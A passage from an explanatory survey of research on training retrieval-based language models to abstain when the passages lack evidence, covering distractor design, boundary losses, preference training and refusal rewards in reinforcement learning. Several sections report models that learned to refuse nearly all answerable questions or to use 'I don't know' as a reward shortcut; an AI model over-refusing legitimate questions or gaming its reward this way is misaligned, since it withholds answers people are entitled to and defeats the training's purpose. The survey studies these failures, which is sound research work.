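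The instruction to abstain worked much less well. It reduced unsupported answers to between 7% and 17% on the three multi-hop datasets, whose questions combine several facts, but the model still answered 99.61% of the unsupported TriviaQA questions. Li and colleagues attribute this to memory, since TriviaQA asks for single facts that a model is likely to know. The instruction also made the model decline about 36% of the supported questions, judging by its abstention F1 of 63.24% and its unsupported-answer rates.

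Divide-Then-Align, a form of preference training, never produced an abstention in this test. Its accuracy was also only half that of answer-only training.

### Would a confidence threshold do as well?

A developer could instead keep the answer-only model and discard its least confident answers. Li and colleagues tested this, measuring confidence as the geometric mean of the generated tokens' probabilities. At a risk limit of 10%, the answer-only model covered 1.33% of the test inputs, compared with 86.96% for Regime Boundary Alignment. Correct abstentions must count as successes in the second figure, because only half of the inputs support an answer.

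However, average token probability is a fairly weak confidence score. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only for accuracy, then added a classifier that predicts errors from the hidden states, the vectors a model computes internally. At equal coverage, this method's average risk was 8.1 percentage points lower than that of R-tuning, which trains the model itself to say "I don't know."

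Those experiments used factual questions without a context. Kamath and colleagues found that a score can predict errors but be of little use for detecting missing evidence, so the advantage may not carry over. But a better score might have narrowed the gap that Li and colleagues found.

### Why the distractors have to match the question

Two of the controls in the table show why both the answer targets and the matched distractors are necessary. When Li and colleagues removed the answer targets, the model abstained on every question.

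In the other control, they kept the answer targets but took the distractors for each abstention example from a different question. Accuracy hardly changed, but the model answered between 50% and 59% of the unsupported questions on the multi-hop datasets and 99.22% on TriviaQA. The model had apparently learned to abstain when the passages were off topic. Abdumalikov and colleagues found the same weakness in a model they trained on random passages.

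Untrained models also abstain less often when the distractors are related to the question. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes tests on legal questions whose supporting passage was missing. Models refused 95.0% of the time when the remaining passages were random, but only 74–77% when a search method had chosen passages on the same topic.

The answerable training examples may also contribute to the failure on TriviaQA. If the model can already answer a question from memory, it can match the target without using the passage. In *DisentQA*, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) tested a way to prevent this. They trained T5, an earlier language model, on Natural Questions with the original passages and with empty or random ones, using "unanswerable" as the target for the empty and random passages. The model abstained on every empty passage but on only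 27.69% of the random ones, even though it had been trained on both.

The researchers then added passages in which they had replaced the answer with another name, and made that name the target. Abstention on random contexts rose to 99.34%, while accuracy on the original passages fell from 80.81% to 78.32%. Training on these examples penalises answering from memory, which may be why they helped so much. Abdumalikov and colleagues got 98% abstention on random passages without such examples, so the examples are not always necessary. Li and colleagues' training contexts contain no such substitutions.

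### What exact match hides

The untrained model's accuracy of 2.85% is a poor measure of how well it can read, because exact match rejects a right answer given in a full sentence. In an example from *RE-Adapt* (2024), Llama 3 is asked how many episodes of *Dragon Ball Z* there are and correctly answers 291, but it fails exact match because it answers in full sentences.

The instruction to abstain raised the untrained model's score from 2.85% to 30.06% without teaching it anything about the passages. The score most likely rose because the instruction made the answers shorter. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) shows that the form of an answer can greatly affect its score. Training on a single example per task raised the share of responses in the correct format from 27% to 97%, and exact match from 12.78% to 43%. Random guesses in the correct format scored almost as high,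 at 42.6%.

Most of the rise from 2.85% to 66.13% may therefore come from learning to give short answers. This does not undermine the comparison between answer-only training and Regime Boundary Alignment, because both teach the same format. Comparisons with the untrained model or Divide-Then-Align are less reliable. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the ranking of models changed when human or automatic judges replaced exact match. Joren and colleagues used a language model as a judge because it handles differences in wording better than exact match does.

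The untrained model's unsupported-answer rate of 100% may be too high for a similar reason. Li and colleagues identify abstentions with fixed rules about wording, which may miss refusals phrased in other ways.

### Where the training failed

The training and test negatives come from the same procedure, so a score of 0% shows only that the model can recognise this kind of context when the question is new. Li and colleagues also tested the finished model on other kinds of insufficient context.

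| Insufficient context | Answer-only: answered (%) | Regime Boundary Alignment: answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distractors from BM25 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Distractors from a dense retriever | 100.00 | 0.10 |
| One supporting document, the rest missing | 100.00 | 83.07 |
| Controlled examples, "seen" set | 100.00 | 97.62 |
| Controlled examples, unseen template | 100.00 | 76.50 |
| Controlled examples, semantic negation | 100.00 | 99.30 |

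A dense retriever compares numerical representations of meaning instead of matching words. The model almost always abstained when the distractors came from a dense retriever, so it had not merely learned the quirks of BM25. But these contexts also lacked every supporting document. When one supporting document remained, the model answered 83% of the time.

The training data may explain this. The target was an answer when the context contained all of the question's supporting passages and an abstention when it contained none, and no training example contained only some of them. A model could therefore fit the data perfectly by answering whenever it recognised any supporting passage, without checking whether the evidence was complete. Given passages A and C, such a model would recognise that A is about the author of *Grey Harbour* and then answer "Oslo."

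Some of the 83% may be legitimate answers, since a comparison question can remain answerable after one document is removed, but that could hardly explain most of them. Results on the controlled examples were also poor, and those with an unseen template ranged from 66% to 95% across runs.

Partial evidence is also a problem for models without this training. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked multiple-choice questions such as which disease the drug lovastatin treats. For lovastatin, the correct answer was familial hyperlipidemia, but some pages named only the broader family, hyperlipidemia. One option was "Not enough information to tell." Qwen2.5 7B chose it on 83.8% of the questions whose page mentioned neither the disease nor its family, but on 55.3% of those whose page named only the family.

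The questions in the two groups differed in difficulty, so the researchers also compared each question with and without its page. Across three models, a page that named only the disease's family reduced abstention by 13.8 points relative to an uninformative page. The researchers then edited pages that named the exact disease. Abstention was 17.4 points lower when they replaced the name with that of its family than when they deleted the sentence. The family name was not enough to determine the answer, but it made the models more likely to guess. Explicitly instructing the models to abstain in such cases did not solve the problem.

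Training on one kind of failure can also leave other kinds uncorrected when the model is given no context. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes models that learned to refuse one type of question they would get wrong but refused only 28% of another type.

Trained abstention may also fail when the prompt changes. Li and colleagues tested their model with the same prompt they used in training. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the test prompts omitted this instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. Regime Boundary Alignment might be more robust, but finding out would require a test with a different prompt.

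### Adding partial evidence to the training

If a model never practises abstaining on partial evidence, one remedy is to add examples of this to its training. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* with a method called Evidence Sufficiency Boundary Training, which gives each question four contexts with increasing amounts of evidence.

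| Level | Evidence | Passages in the example | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or only weakly related | C | Abstain |
| 1 | Partial | A and C | Abstain |
| 2 | Just sufficient | A and B | "Bergen" |
| 3 | Sufficient, with extra text | A, B and C | "Bergen" |

The model should switch from abstaining to answering between levels 1 and 2. To measure the switch, the researchers define a score at each level,

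*s* = ln *p*(start of the answer) − ln *p*(abstention),

where the start of the answer may be a single token. A positive score means that the model prefers the reference answer to abstaining. The loss has five terms, each multiplied by its own weight:

- The level term is the ordinary loss for the target at each of the four levels.
- The pre-boundary term, max(0, *s*₀ + *m*) + max(0, *s*₁ + *m*), penalises scores at levels 0 and 1 that are not at least *m* below zero.
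- The flip term, max(0, *s*₁ + *m*) + max(0, *m* − *s*₂), requires a clear change of preference between levels 1 and 2.
- The stability term, max(0, *s*₂ − *s*₃ − *δ*), penalises a fall of more than *δ* when the extra text arrives.
- The recall term, max(0, *m* − *s*), applies to ordinary answerable questions, to discourage false abstentions.

The margin *m* can differ between terms. Suppose *m* and *δ* are both 1, and a model's scores at levels 0 to 3 are −3, −0.5, 2 and 0.5. The pre-boundary and flip terms are each 0.5, because the score at level 1 is only 0.5 below zero and the margin is 1. The stability term is also 0.5, because the score falls by 1.5 from level 2 to level 3.

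Flip accuracy is the share of questions whose score first becomes positive at level 2. The example counts as a success despite the three penalties. Flip accuracy only requires the model to rank the start of the reference answer above an abstention, not to produce the right answer.

### What the extra loss terms add

Sato and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on 2,400 questions, 800 each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Each question had four contexts, which made 9,600 examples. Sato and colleagues compared the method with answer-only training, a version of R-tuning, and a token-level method that they adapted from earlier work.

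The original token-level method comes from Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*. It deals with facts that a model does not know, so it needs no unanswerable questions. The researchers add a rejection token to the vocabulary. When the model prefers a wrong token in training, part of the target probability moves from the correct token to the rejection token. The part that moves is

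0.5 × (1 − *p*(correct token)/*p*(most probable token)).

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 and a wrong one 0.4, the rejection token receives 0.375 of the target and the correct token keeps 0.625. The search for the best answer uses the rejection token's probability as a penalty on uncertain wording, and the model never writes the token itself. For their baseline, Sato and colleagues changed this method by making rejection the target for levels 0 and 1, so the baseline learned from the same four-level labels as their own method.

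| Measure | Boundary training | Token-level | R-tuning version | Answer-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip accuracy | 0.807 | 0.781 | 0.412 | 0.000 |
| Abstention at levels 0 and 1 | 0.934 | 0.925 | 0.904 | 0.000 |
| Positive score at level 2 | 0.833 | 0.930 | 0.570 | 1.000 |
| Stable score at level 3 | 0.719 | 0.904 | 0.456 | 0.658 |
| Unsupported answers, unanswerable questions | 0.095 | 0.101 | 0.163 | 0.778 |
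| F1, ordinary questions | 0.584 | 0.590 | 0.544 | 0.660 |
| False abstention, ordinary questions | 0.234 | 0.236 | 0.247 | 0.000 |

Most of the improvement over answer-only training seems to come from the labels. The token-level baseline used those labels without the extra loss terms and reached a flip accuracy of 0.781. The extra terms may account for the remaining 0.026, although the two methods also generate answers differently. With one training run per method, a difference this small could be due to chance.

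The token-level baseline was better at answering once it had enough evidence. Its score was positive at level 2 for 93.0% of questions, compared with 83.3% for boundary training, and it was much more stable when extra text was added. However, it answered too early more often, already preferring the answer at an earlier level in 14.9% of questions, compared with 2.6% for boundary training. These figures are the share of positive scores at level 2 minus flip accuracy. A developer who cares more about losing correct answers than about giving unsupported ones might therefore choose the token-level method.

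Boundary training had a slightly lower unsupported-answer rate than the baseline on held-out unanswerable questions, 9.5% against 10.1%. It did better on HotpotQA and MuSiQue but worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where its rate was 18.0% and the baseline's was 16.7%. An automatic judge decided whether the context supported each answer, so an answer to a question labelled unanswerable did not necessarily count as unsupported.

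The result for answer-only training suggests that the labels or the judge are unreliable. That model never abstained at levels 0 and 1, yet only 77.8% of its responses to the held-out questions counted as unsupported. If it answered all of them, the judge found support for 22.2% of its answers to questions that supposedly had no supporting evidence. An error that large in either the labels or the judgments would matter far more than the 0.6-point difference between the two best methods.

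Training on partial evidence appears to help models abstain when the evidence is partial. Boundary training abstained on 93.4% of the contexts at levels 0 and 1 combined. Even if every mistake occurred at level 1, where the evidence is partial, it abstained on about 87% of those contexts. Regime Boundary Alignment abstained on only 17% of the partial contexts in its own test. The two tests used different models and contexts, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large.

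However, the partial contexts in boundary training may have been easier. Sato and colleagues discarded a question if its context at level 0 or 1 leaked the answer. If that excluded every context containing the answer string, the model never had to reject passages B and C, which mention Bergen but do not link Ida Venn to the book. It could then do well by checking whether a suitable answer was present, without following the whole chain of facts.

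### The price in correct answers

Boundary training reduced F1 on ordinary questions from 0.660 to 0.584, whereas Li and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy. One possible reason is that contexts with partial evidence are harder to distinguish from sufficient ones than contexts with only distractors are, so a model that learns to reject partial evidence may also reject more sufficient contexts. The smaller model may also have contributed.

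The model trained with boundary training declined 23.4% of the ordinary questions but lost only 7.6 points of F1, because it mostly declined questions it was likely to get wrong. If its other answers were as good as those of the answer-only model, the questions it declined would have earned an average F1 of about 0.32, compared with 0.76 for the rest.

Some of those abstentions may have been correct, because Sato and colleagues limited contexts to 1,400 characters, which could have cut off some of the evidence. The judge found no support for 24.8% of the answer-only model's answers to these supposedly answerable questions, a share close to the false-abstention rates of the other three methods. Without results for individual questions, there is no way to tell how many of the questions with unsupported answers are also ones the other methods abstained on.

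Other models trained to abstain have lost much more accuracy. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two models trained with Trust-Align, a method that Song and colleagues introduced with Trust-Score. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model declined 395 answerable questions, which were only slightly harder than average: the other systems in the benchmark answered 65.7% of them correctly, compared with 68.5% of all answerable questions. Without the training, the smaller model would have answered 43.2% of the questions it declined correctly.

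*DeclineCraft* concludes that training with the evidence removed moves a model along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving the trade-off. When Joren and colleagues replaced some training answers with "I don't know," their models often gave more correct answers than before, but still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

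## What do preference training and reinforcement learning add?

The training methods described so far teach a model to imitate a target response. Preference optimisation instead uses two responses to the same input, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. The model therefore also learns from examples of what not to write.

In reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, the model writes several responses and a program scores each one, for example by comparing it with the reference answer. Training makes the high-scoring responses more likely, so it doesn't require written target responses, but someone has to decide how many points an abstention gets.

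Preference training and reinforcement learning could both reduce false abstentions. When the target answer is "Bergen," imitation training penalises "I don't know" no more than any other wrong response, whereas a preference pair or a reward can penalise it specifically.

### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, start with Llama models that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer from noisy search results, and which rarely or never abstained. They sort questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and a third dataset, WebQuestions, with two tests:

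- To estimate what the model knows, they sample several answers without any passages. The model counts as knowing the answer if a large enough share of the samples contains the reference answer.
- To find out what the passages contain, they ask GPT-4o whether the three retrieved passages state or directly imply the answer. In a check of 100 cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators 93% of the time, compared with 76% for a search for the answer string.

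The two tests produce four groups, each with its own preference pairs.

| Model knows the answer | Passages contain it | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reference answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | Reference answer | "I don't know"; wrong answers given with the passages |
| No | Yes | Reference answer | "I don't know"; wrong answers given with or without the passages |
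| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answers given with or without the passages; the reference answer |

When neither source contains the answer, even the reference answer is a rejected response, because learning to produce it would teach the model to guess.

If *p* is the probability of the preferred response and *q* that of the rejected one, the preference loss is

−ln *σ*(*τ*(ln *p* − ln *q*)),

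where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) and *τ* is a scaling factor. With *τ* = 1, this simplifies to −ln(*p*/(*p* + *q*)). Suppose that "Bergen" is preferred with a probability of 0.2, and "I don't know" is rejected with a probability of 0.6. The loss is 1.39. Lowering the probability of "I don't know" to 0.05 reduces the loss to 0.22, although "Bergen" is no more likely than before. Sun and colleagues noticed that training did mostly suppress the rejected responses, so they added the ordinary imitation loss on the preferred ones. A third, less important term trains the model to predict which group a question belongs to.

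They tested the models on 3,000 questions. The next table converts their results for Llama 2 7B into shares of all the test questions. An abstention is correct here if neither the model's memory nor the passages contain the answer.

| Training | Correct answers (%) | Wrong answers (%) | Correct abstentions (%) | False abstentions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.2 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
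| Without the preference loss | 25.5 | 12.1 | 26.9 | 35.5 |
| Without the imitation loss | 35.9 | 62.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Divide-Then-Align | 41.9 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 13.8 |

Sun and colleagues count both correct answers and correct abstentions as accurate, and accuracy by this definition rose from 46.2% to 64.1%. The share of questions the model answered correctly fell by about 4 percentage points, while the share it answered wrongly fell by about 32.

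The model learned to abstain through the imitation loss, but without the preference loss it declined 54% of the questions it should have answered, compared with 21% for the full method. Sun and colleagues recovered much of the difference more simply, by putting three worked examples in the prompt of a model trained only by imitation. Its share of correct answers (41.5%) was almost as high as the full method's, but its share of wrong answers (30.0%) was higher.

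### A different rule about memory

Divide-Then-Align follows a version of the looser rule. If a model reliably answers "Bergen" without any passages, the method trains it to give the same answer when given only passages A and C.

The correct response therefore depends on the model. In TriviaQA's test data, the retrieved passages lacked the answer to 4,697 questions. Llama 2 7B could answer 1,109 of these anyway and Llama 3 8B could answer 1,721, so Llama 3 8B should abstain on about 600 fewer questions. Under the strict rule, both should abstain on all 4,697.

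Sun and colleagues also trained a version that based its labels on the passages alone, which is close to the strict rule. Its accuracy was 58.9%, compared with 64.1% for the full method. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. When only the model's memory contained the answer, correct answers fell from 68.9% with the full method to 43.4% with this version, which would be an improvement under the strict rule. But when only the passages contained the answer, correct answers fell from 52.8% to 41.7%, which is a loss under either rule.

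*UniKnow* (2025) uses four similar scenarios, based on whether the model knows the answer and whether the context is informative. When both are true, *UniKnow* considers only cases where memory and context conflict, since otherwise there is nothing to correct. When the model knows the answer but the context is uninformative, it should answer from memory. It should abstain only when neither source provides the answer. *UniKnow* trains by imitation, so it shares Divide-Then-Align's rule but not its use of preferences. *Trust Within?*, by Feng, Jiang and colleagues, also treats reliable memory as a valid source when training search agents, which are models that decide what to look up.

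A test that forbids answers from memory therefore measures something these methods are not designed to achieve. This may partly explain why Divide-Then-Align never abstained in Li and colleagues' comparison. It can hardly be the whole explanation, because the method is also meant to make a model decline questions it cannot answer from memory.

### Rewarding the decision before the answer

In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a model to judge whether its evidence is sufficient. They collect passages for each question in five ways: supplying the supporting passages directly, searching by keyword, searching by meaning, searching by meaning and then reranking the results, and choosing passages at random. The distractors therefore range from obviously irrelevant to closely related.

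For each retrieval method, they randomly assign half of the questions to be answerable. If a supporting passage is missing from the context for one of these questions, they add it in place of the lowest-ranked passage. For the other half, they replace every supporting passage with a distractor. The number of passages stays the same, so the model cannot use context length as a clue to whether a question is answerable. The split differs between retrieval methods, so the same question can appear with sufficient evidence in one example and without it in another.

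The program then scores each response in stages:

1. A response in the required format earns 0.5. Any other response earns 0 and the scoring stops.
2. The model must declare whether the evidence is sufficient. The right choice adds 1, and the wrong one ends the scoring at 0.5.
3. If the model rightly declares the evidence sufficient, it earns further points for quoting the marked evidence and giving the reference answer. Both scores use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

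Given only passage C, a model earns 1.5 if it classifies the evidence as insufficient, but only 0.5 if it gives "Bergen" as a supported answer, even though that answer is right. The order of the stages therefore removes the reward for guessing correctly.

After stating that the evidence is insufficient, the model may still add an answer from memory. This answer does not affect the reward, and the evaluation counts the response as an abstention because it warns the reader.

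Zhao and colleagues tested the models on HotpotQA and on QASPER, a dataset of questions about research papers. They counted a question as unanswerable when a real search had failed to find its marked evidence. A language model judged the responses.

| Model | HotpotQA: correct if answerable (%) | HotpotQA: abstains if unanswerable (%) | QASPER: correct if answerable (%) | QASPER: abstains if unanswerable (%) |
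|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, three worked examples | 89.5 | 60.8 | 78.8 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 84.1 | 44.1 | 62.3 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Trust-Align | 11.5 | 96.6 | 36.8 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARENA | 90.5 | 38.7 | 73.5 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 91.6 | 66.2 | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 87.5 | 50.5 | 62.8 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRACE | 88.9 | 44.6 | 70.1 | 74.5 |

With Qwen3-4B, GRACE gave the best balance on both datasets. Trust-Align made the model refuse most answerable HotpotQA questions. ARENA, a reinforcement learning method whose reward does not cover missing evidence, made the model answer most of the unanswerable ones.

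The advantage over imitation is less certain than these results suggest. With Llama on HotpotQA, imitating the same data gave higher overall accuracy (72.4%) than GRACE (70.8%). The imitation targets also contained no reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues say may have led the models to memorise answer templates. Each result comes from a single training run.

GRACE's weakest results were on unanswerable HotpotQA questions, possibly because the unanswerable training contexts contained neither of the two supporting passages, whereas real retrieval failures include contexts with one of them. Li and colleagues found the same gap in Regime Boundary Alignment.

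How the contexts were built and how the reward was defined both affected the results. When Zhao and colleagues paired answerable questions with only their supporting passages and unanswerable ones with randomly chosen distractors, abstention on unanswerable HotpotQA questions fell from 66.2% to 59.8%, and the ROUGE-L score for quoted evidence fell from 70.4 to 45.4. A reward that required exact matches cut the evidence score to 21.8 but barely changed accuracy, so a model can learn to give the right answer without learning to quote the evidence for it.

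According to the paper, one limitation is that training needs key evidence marked for every question. The program uses these marks both to remove the supporting text and to score the quotations.

### Learning to answer first and refuse later

Sim and colleagues' method, Ground-GRPO, divides the training differently. The first stage uses 300 answerable questions to teach the model to answer and cite documents. The second uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and adds a reward for refusing. The questions come from ASQA, QAMPARI (whose answers are lists) and ELI5 (whose answers are long explanations).

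For a correctly formatted response, the main rewards are as follows.

| Question | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Statement contains a reference answer | 0.5 |
| Answerable | Citation for such a statement is right | 0.5 more |
| Answerable | Citation for such a statement is wrong | 0.5 less |
| Answerable, second stage | Any response except a refusal | 0.5 more |
| Unanswerable, second stage | Refusal close to the standard wording | 0.85 to 1 |

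Let *s* be the probability that a question is answerable, and suppose that if it is, the model can give one correct statement with the right citation. With these numbers, the average second-stage reward is 1.5*s* for answering and 1 − *s* for a perfectly worded refusal. Answering has the higher average reward when *s* exceeds 0.4, so a model that maximizes reward will answer questions with *s* between 0.4 and 0.5, even though they are probably unanswerable.

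In seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, training in both stages gave a higher Trust-Score than training in the second stage alone. A model that can already answer and cite correctly receives more varied rewards, which may help it learn when to refuse.

Sim and colleagues also compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they respond, with instruction-tuned versions that respond directly. Before Ground-GRPO training, and without worked examples in the prompt, the reasoning models had a higher Trust-Score in 8 of 9 settings. The largest gains were in grounded refusal. Ground-GRPO then raised Trust-Score by an average of 11.5 points for the reasoning models and 7.0 points for the instruction-tuned models.

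The comparison is clearest for the two Qwen3 models because the researchers could turn reasoning on and off. For Llama 3.1, DeepSeek had trained the reasoning version further, so other differences may have contributed. The benefit may not extend to other kinds of unanswerable question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, cite a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that reasoning models often abstain less well even as their answers become more accurate.

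For instruction-tuned models, reinforcement learning was not clearly better than imitation. On ASQA, Ground-GRPO alone gave Qwen3-4B a Trust-Score of 55.5, compared with 61.3 for imitating GPT-4's responses and 64.0 for imitation followed by Ground-GRPO. The imitation data was about three times larger, which may explain some of imitation's advantage. On QAMPARI, adding Ground-GRPO after imitation lowered the score for all four models tested.

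The version of Llama 3.1 that answered every question after the training was one of these instruction-tuned models. Before the training, it had answered only 1–4% of the questions.

### When a refusal earns too much or too little

A badly chosen refusal reward can train a model to refuse every question or to refuse none. Suppose a model sees ten questions. The passages support answers to six of them, and the model gets these right 80% of the time. The other four are unsupported, and a guess matches the reference answer 10% of the time. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and a refusal earns *r*. The table gives the expected total for three strategies.

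| Strategy | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all ten | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Refuse the four unsupported questions | 4.8 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| Refuse all ten | 0.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |

Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is greater than *r*, the reward for abstaining. The model therefore gets the most reward by answering everything when *r* is 0 and by refusing everything when *r* is 0.9. Only values between 0.1 and 0.8 favour the right behaviour. This gives *r* the same role as the threshold *k*/(1 + *k*) when wrong answers carry a penalty of *k*. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats a fixed reward of this kind as the setting that controls how often a model abstains.

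Standard reinforcement learning for question answering corresponds to *r* = 0. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B as a search agent with an exact-match reward, using only answerable questions. They tested it on questions whose evidence they had deleted from the searchable collection. Its abstention rate on these questions fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run, within 100 training steps. Abstention was only weakly related to missing evidence to begin with, since every model they tested abstained just 5–10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present.

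The range of suitable rewards also changes during training. A model that has not yet learned to search may have only a 3% chance of answering a question correctly, so even *r* = 0.05 makes refusal the better choice. If it then stops searching, it may never improve. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B without first showing it examples of successful searches, a refusal reward of 0.05 led it to refuse 99.9% of the questions and answer none correctly.

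The training algorithm can make this worse. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same question and calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose a group has 15 wrong answers and one refusal. With a refusal reward of *r* = 0.05, the mean reward is 0.003 and the standard deviation is 0.012, so the refusal has an advantage of 3.87. With *r* = 0.5, the mean and standard deviation are ten times larger, and the advantage is still 3.87. A tiny refusal reward therefore has as much effect as a large one when no response in the group is correct. If one of the 15 answers were correct, the mean reward for *r* = 0.05 would rise to 0.066, which is more than the refusal earns, so the refusal would have a negative advantage.

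Yang and colleagues prove the equivalent result for penalties, which is that dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty in a group with only refusals and wrong answers. In their experiment, a penalty of 0.1 made the model refuse 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps, although by their formula it should have answered whenever its chance of being right was above 9%. To avoid this, they subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation.

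### A reward that depends on the question

Zhang and colleagues address the problem by giving each question its own refusal reward. They first measure how often an ordinary search agent answers the question correctly. If that share is *p*, the base reward for refusing is

1 − *p*^*γ*,

where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that they call the courage factor, and *p* counts as at least 0.05. For a question that the agent gets right 30% of the time, the refusal reward is 0.7 when *γ* = 1, so refusing pays more than trying. When *γ* = 0.2, the reward is only 0.21 and trying pays more. At that setting, refusal is the better choice only if the chance of success is below about 25%.

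During training, a program compares the model's refusal rate with the rate these estimates predict. It lowers the reward for refusing if the model refuses too often and raises it if the model refuses too rarely. *BAPO* (2026) describes another safeguard, which suspends the refusal reward early in training so that the model does not learn to say "I don't know" as a shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, then applied reinforcement learning. They tested it on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The figures are averages over the three datasets, and precision is the share of attempted answers that were correct.

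| Refusal reward | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 | 55.9 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 | 64.9 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6 | 13.3 | 44.1 | 74.7 |
| Adjusted to the question, *γ* = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 | 66.2 |

The adjusted reward raised precision by 10.3 points and lowered raw accuracy by 2.3. It prevented almost seven wrong answers for every correct answer lost. A fixed reward of 0.2 left about as many wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. The researchers singled out *γ* = 0.2 because it gave the best balance on these same benchmarks, so the result may be slightly too favorable.

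The average combines very different results across datasets. Accuracy rose slightly on HotpotQA and MuSiQue but fell from 59.1% to 50.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the model refused 34.1% of the questions. Some of these refusals may have been justified because the search had failed, but the scores do not distinguish them from refusals made when the passages contained the answer.

The refusal reward has the same weakness when used to measure groundedness. It depends on how often an agent answers the question correctly, so a refusal gets the same reward whether or not the current search found the evidence. A separate reward for citations does depend on evidence, but the judge that assigns it needs a list of the facts required for each answer.

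Yang and colleagues make the main reward depend on the evidence. A correct answer earns full credit only if the search retrieved the passage that states it, and an abstention earns credit only if they have deleted that passage from the collection. They therefore have to locate the evidence for every training question and check that no other passage still gives the answer after the deletion.

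## Is it enough to tell a model that it may abstain?

Training a model to abstain takes examples, computing time and often annotations of the supporting passages. A developer can instead add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to answer only if the text suffices. This takes almost no effort, and the developer needs labels only to measure how well it works.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) measured the effect of adding an abstention instruction to the prompt. The experiments used 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, each with five passages, and three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to fill in a form with a field for the decision, "answer" or "abstain." The basic prompt told them to use only the passages. A second prompt added that they should abstain if the passages did not contain enough information,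 and a third also asked them to reason first about whether the passages were sufficient. The table gives the share of questions answered, averaged over models and datasets.

| Passages | Basic prompt (%) | Instruction to abstain (%) | Instruction and reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 91.7 | 79.3 | 78.5 |
| Related, without the answer | 6.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| One altered to give a wrong answer | 58.2 | 41.6 | 37.8 |

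When the passages lacked the answer, the models rarely answered, even with the basic prompt. The form probably helped, since its decision field indicated that abstaining was allowed. The instruction removed most of the remaining unsupported answers, but it also made the models decline more of the supported questions. Of the 378 answers it suppressed on supported questions, 45.8% had been correct. Li and colleagues found an instruction far less effective on TriviaQA.

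In the last row, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in a supporting passage with a plausible wrong one, which would be like changing passage B to say that Ida Venn was born in Stavanger. Setiawan counts any answer here as a failure, even though "Stavanger" would be grounded in the passage and the prompt instructed the models to rely on the passages. Checking whether a passage is sufficient to answer a question doesn't show whether the passage is true, and with the instruction to abstain, 63% of the answers repeated the planted name.

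The instructed models answered about 63% of these altered questions on Natural Questions but only 20% on HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that a swapped name disturbs the chain of facts in a HotpotQA question. A simpler explanation is that the altered HotpotQA contexts also lacked the question's other supporting passage, so the models had a second reason to abstain.

The effect of an abstention instruction also depends on how well the model follows instructions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a test of 100 questions without context, all of which called for abstention. Three older OpenAI models answered every question when the prompt did not mention abstaining. With an instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained on all 100, but GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on only 62. The test had no answerable questions, so it could not detect false abstentions.

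### Six kinds of unanswerable question

Kirichenko and colleagues tried an instruction on a much wider range of questions. AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable ones, in six groups. In terms of the *Grey Harbour* example, they are:

- **Unknown answer:** nobody recorded where Ida Venn was born.
- **False premise:** the question asks when she won a prize that she never won.
- **Stale information:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
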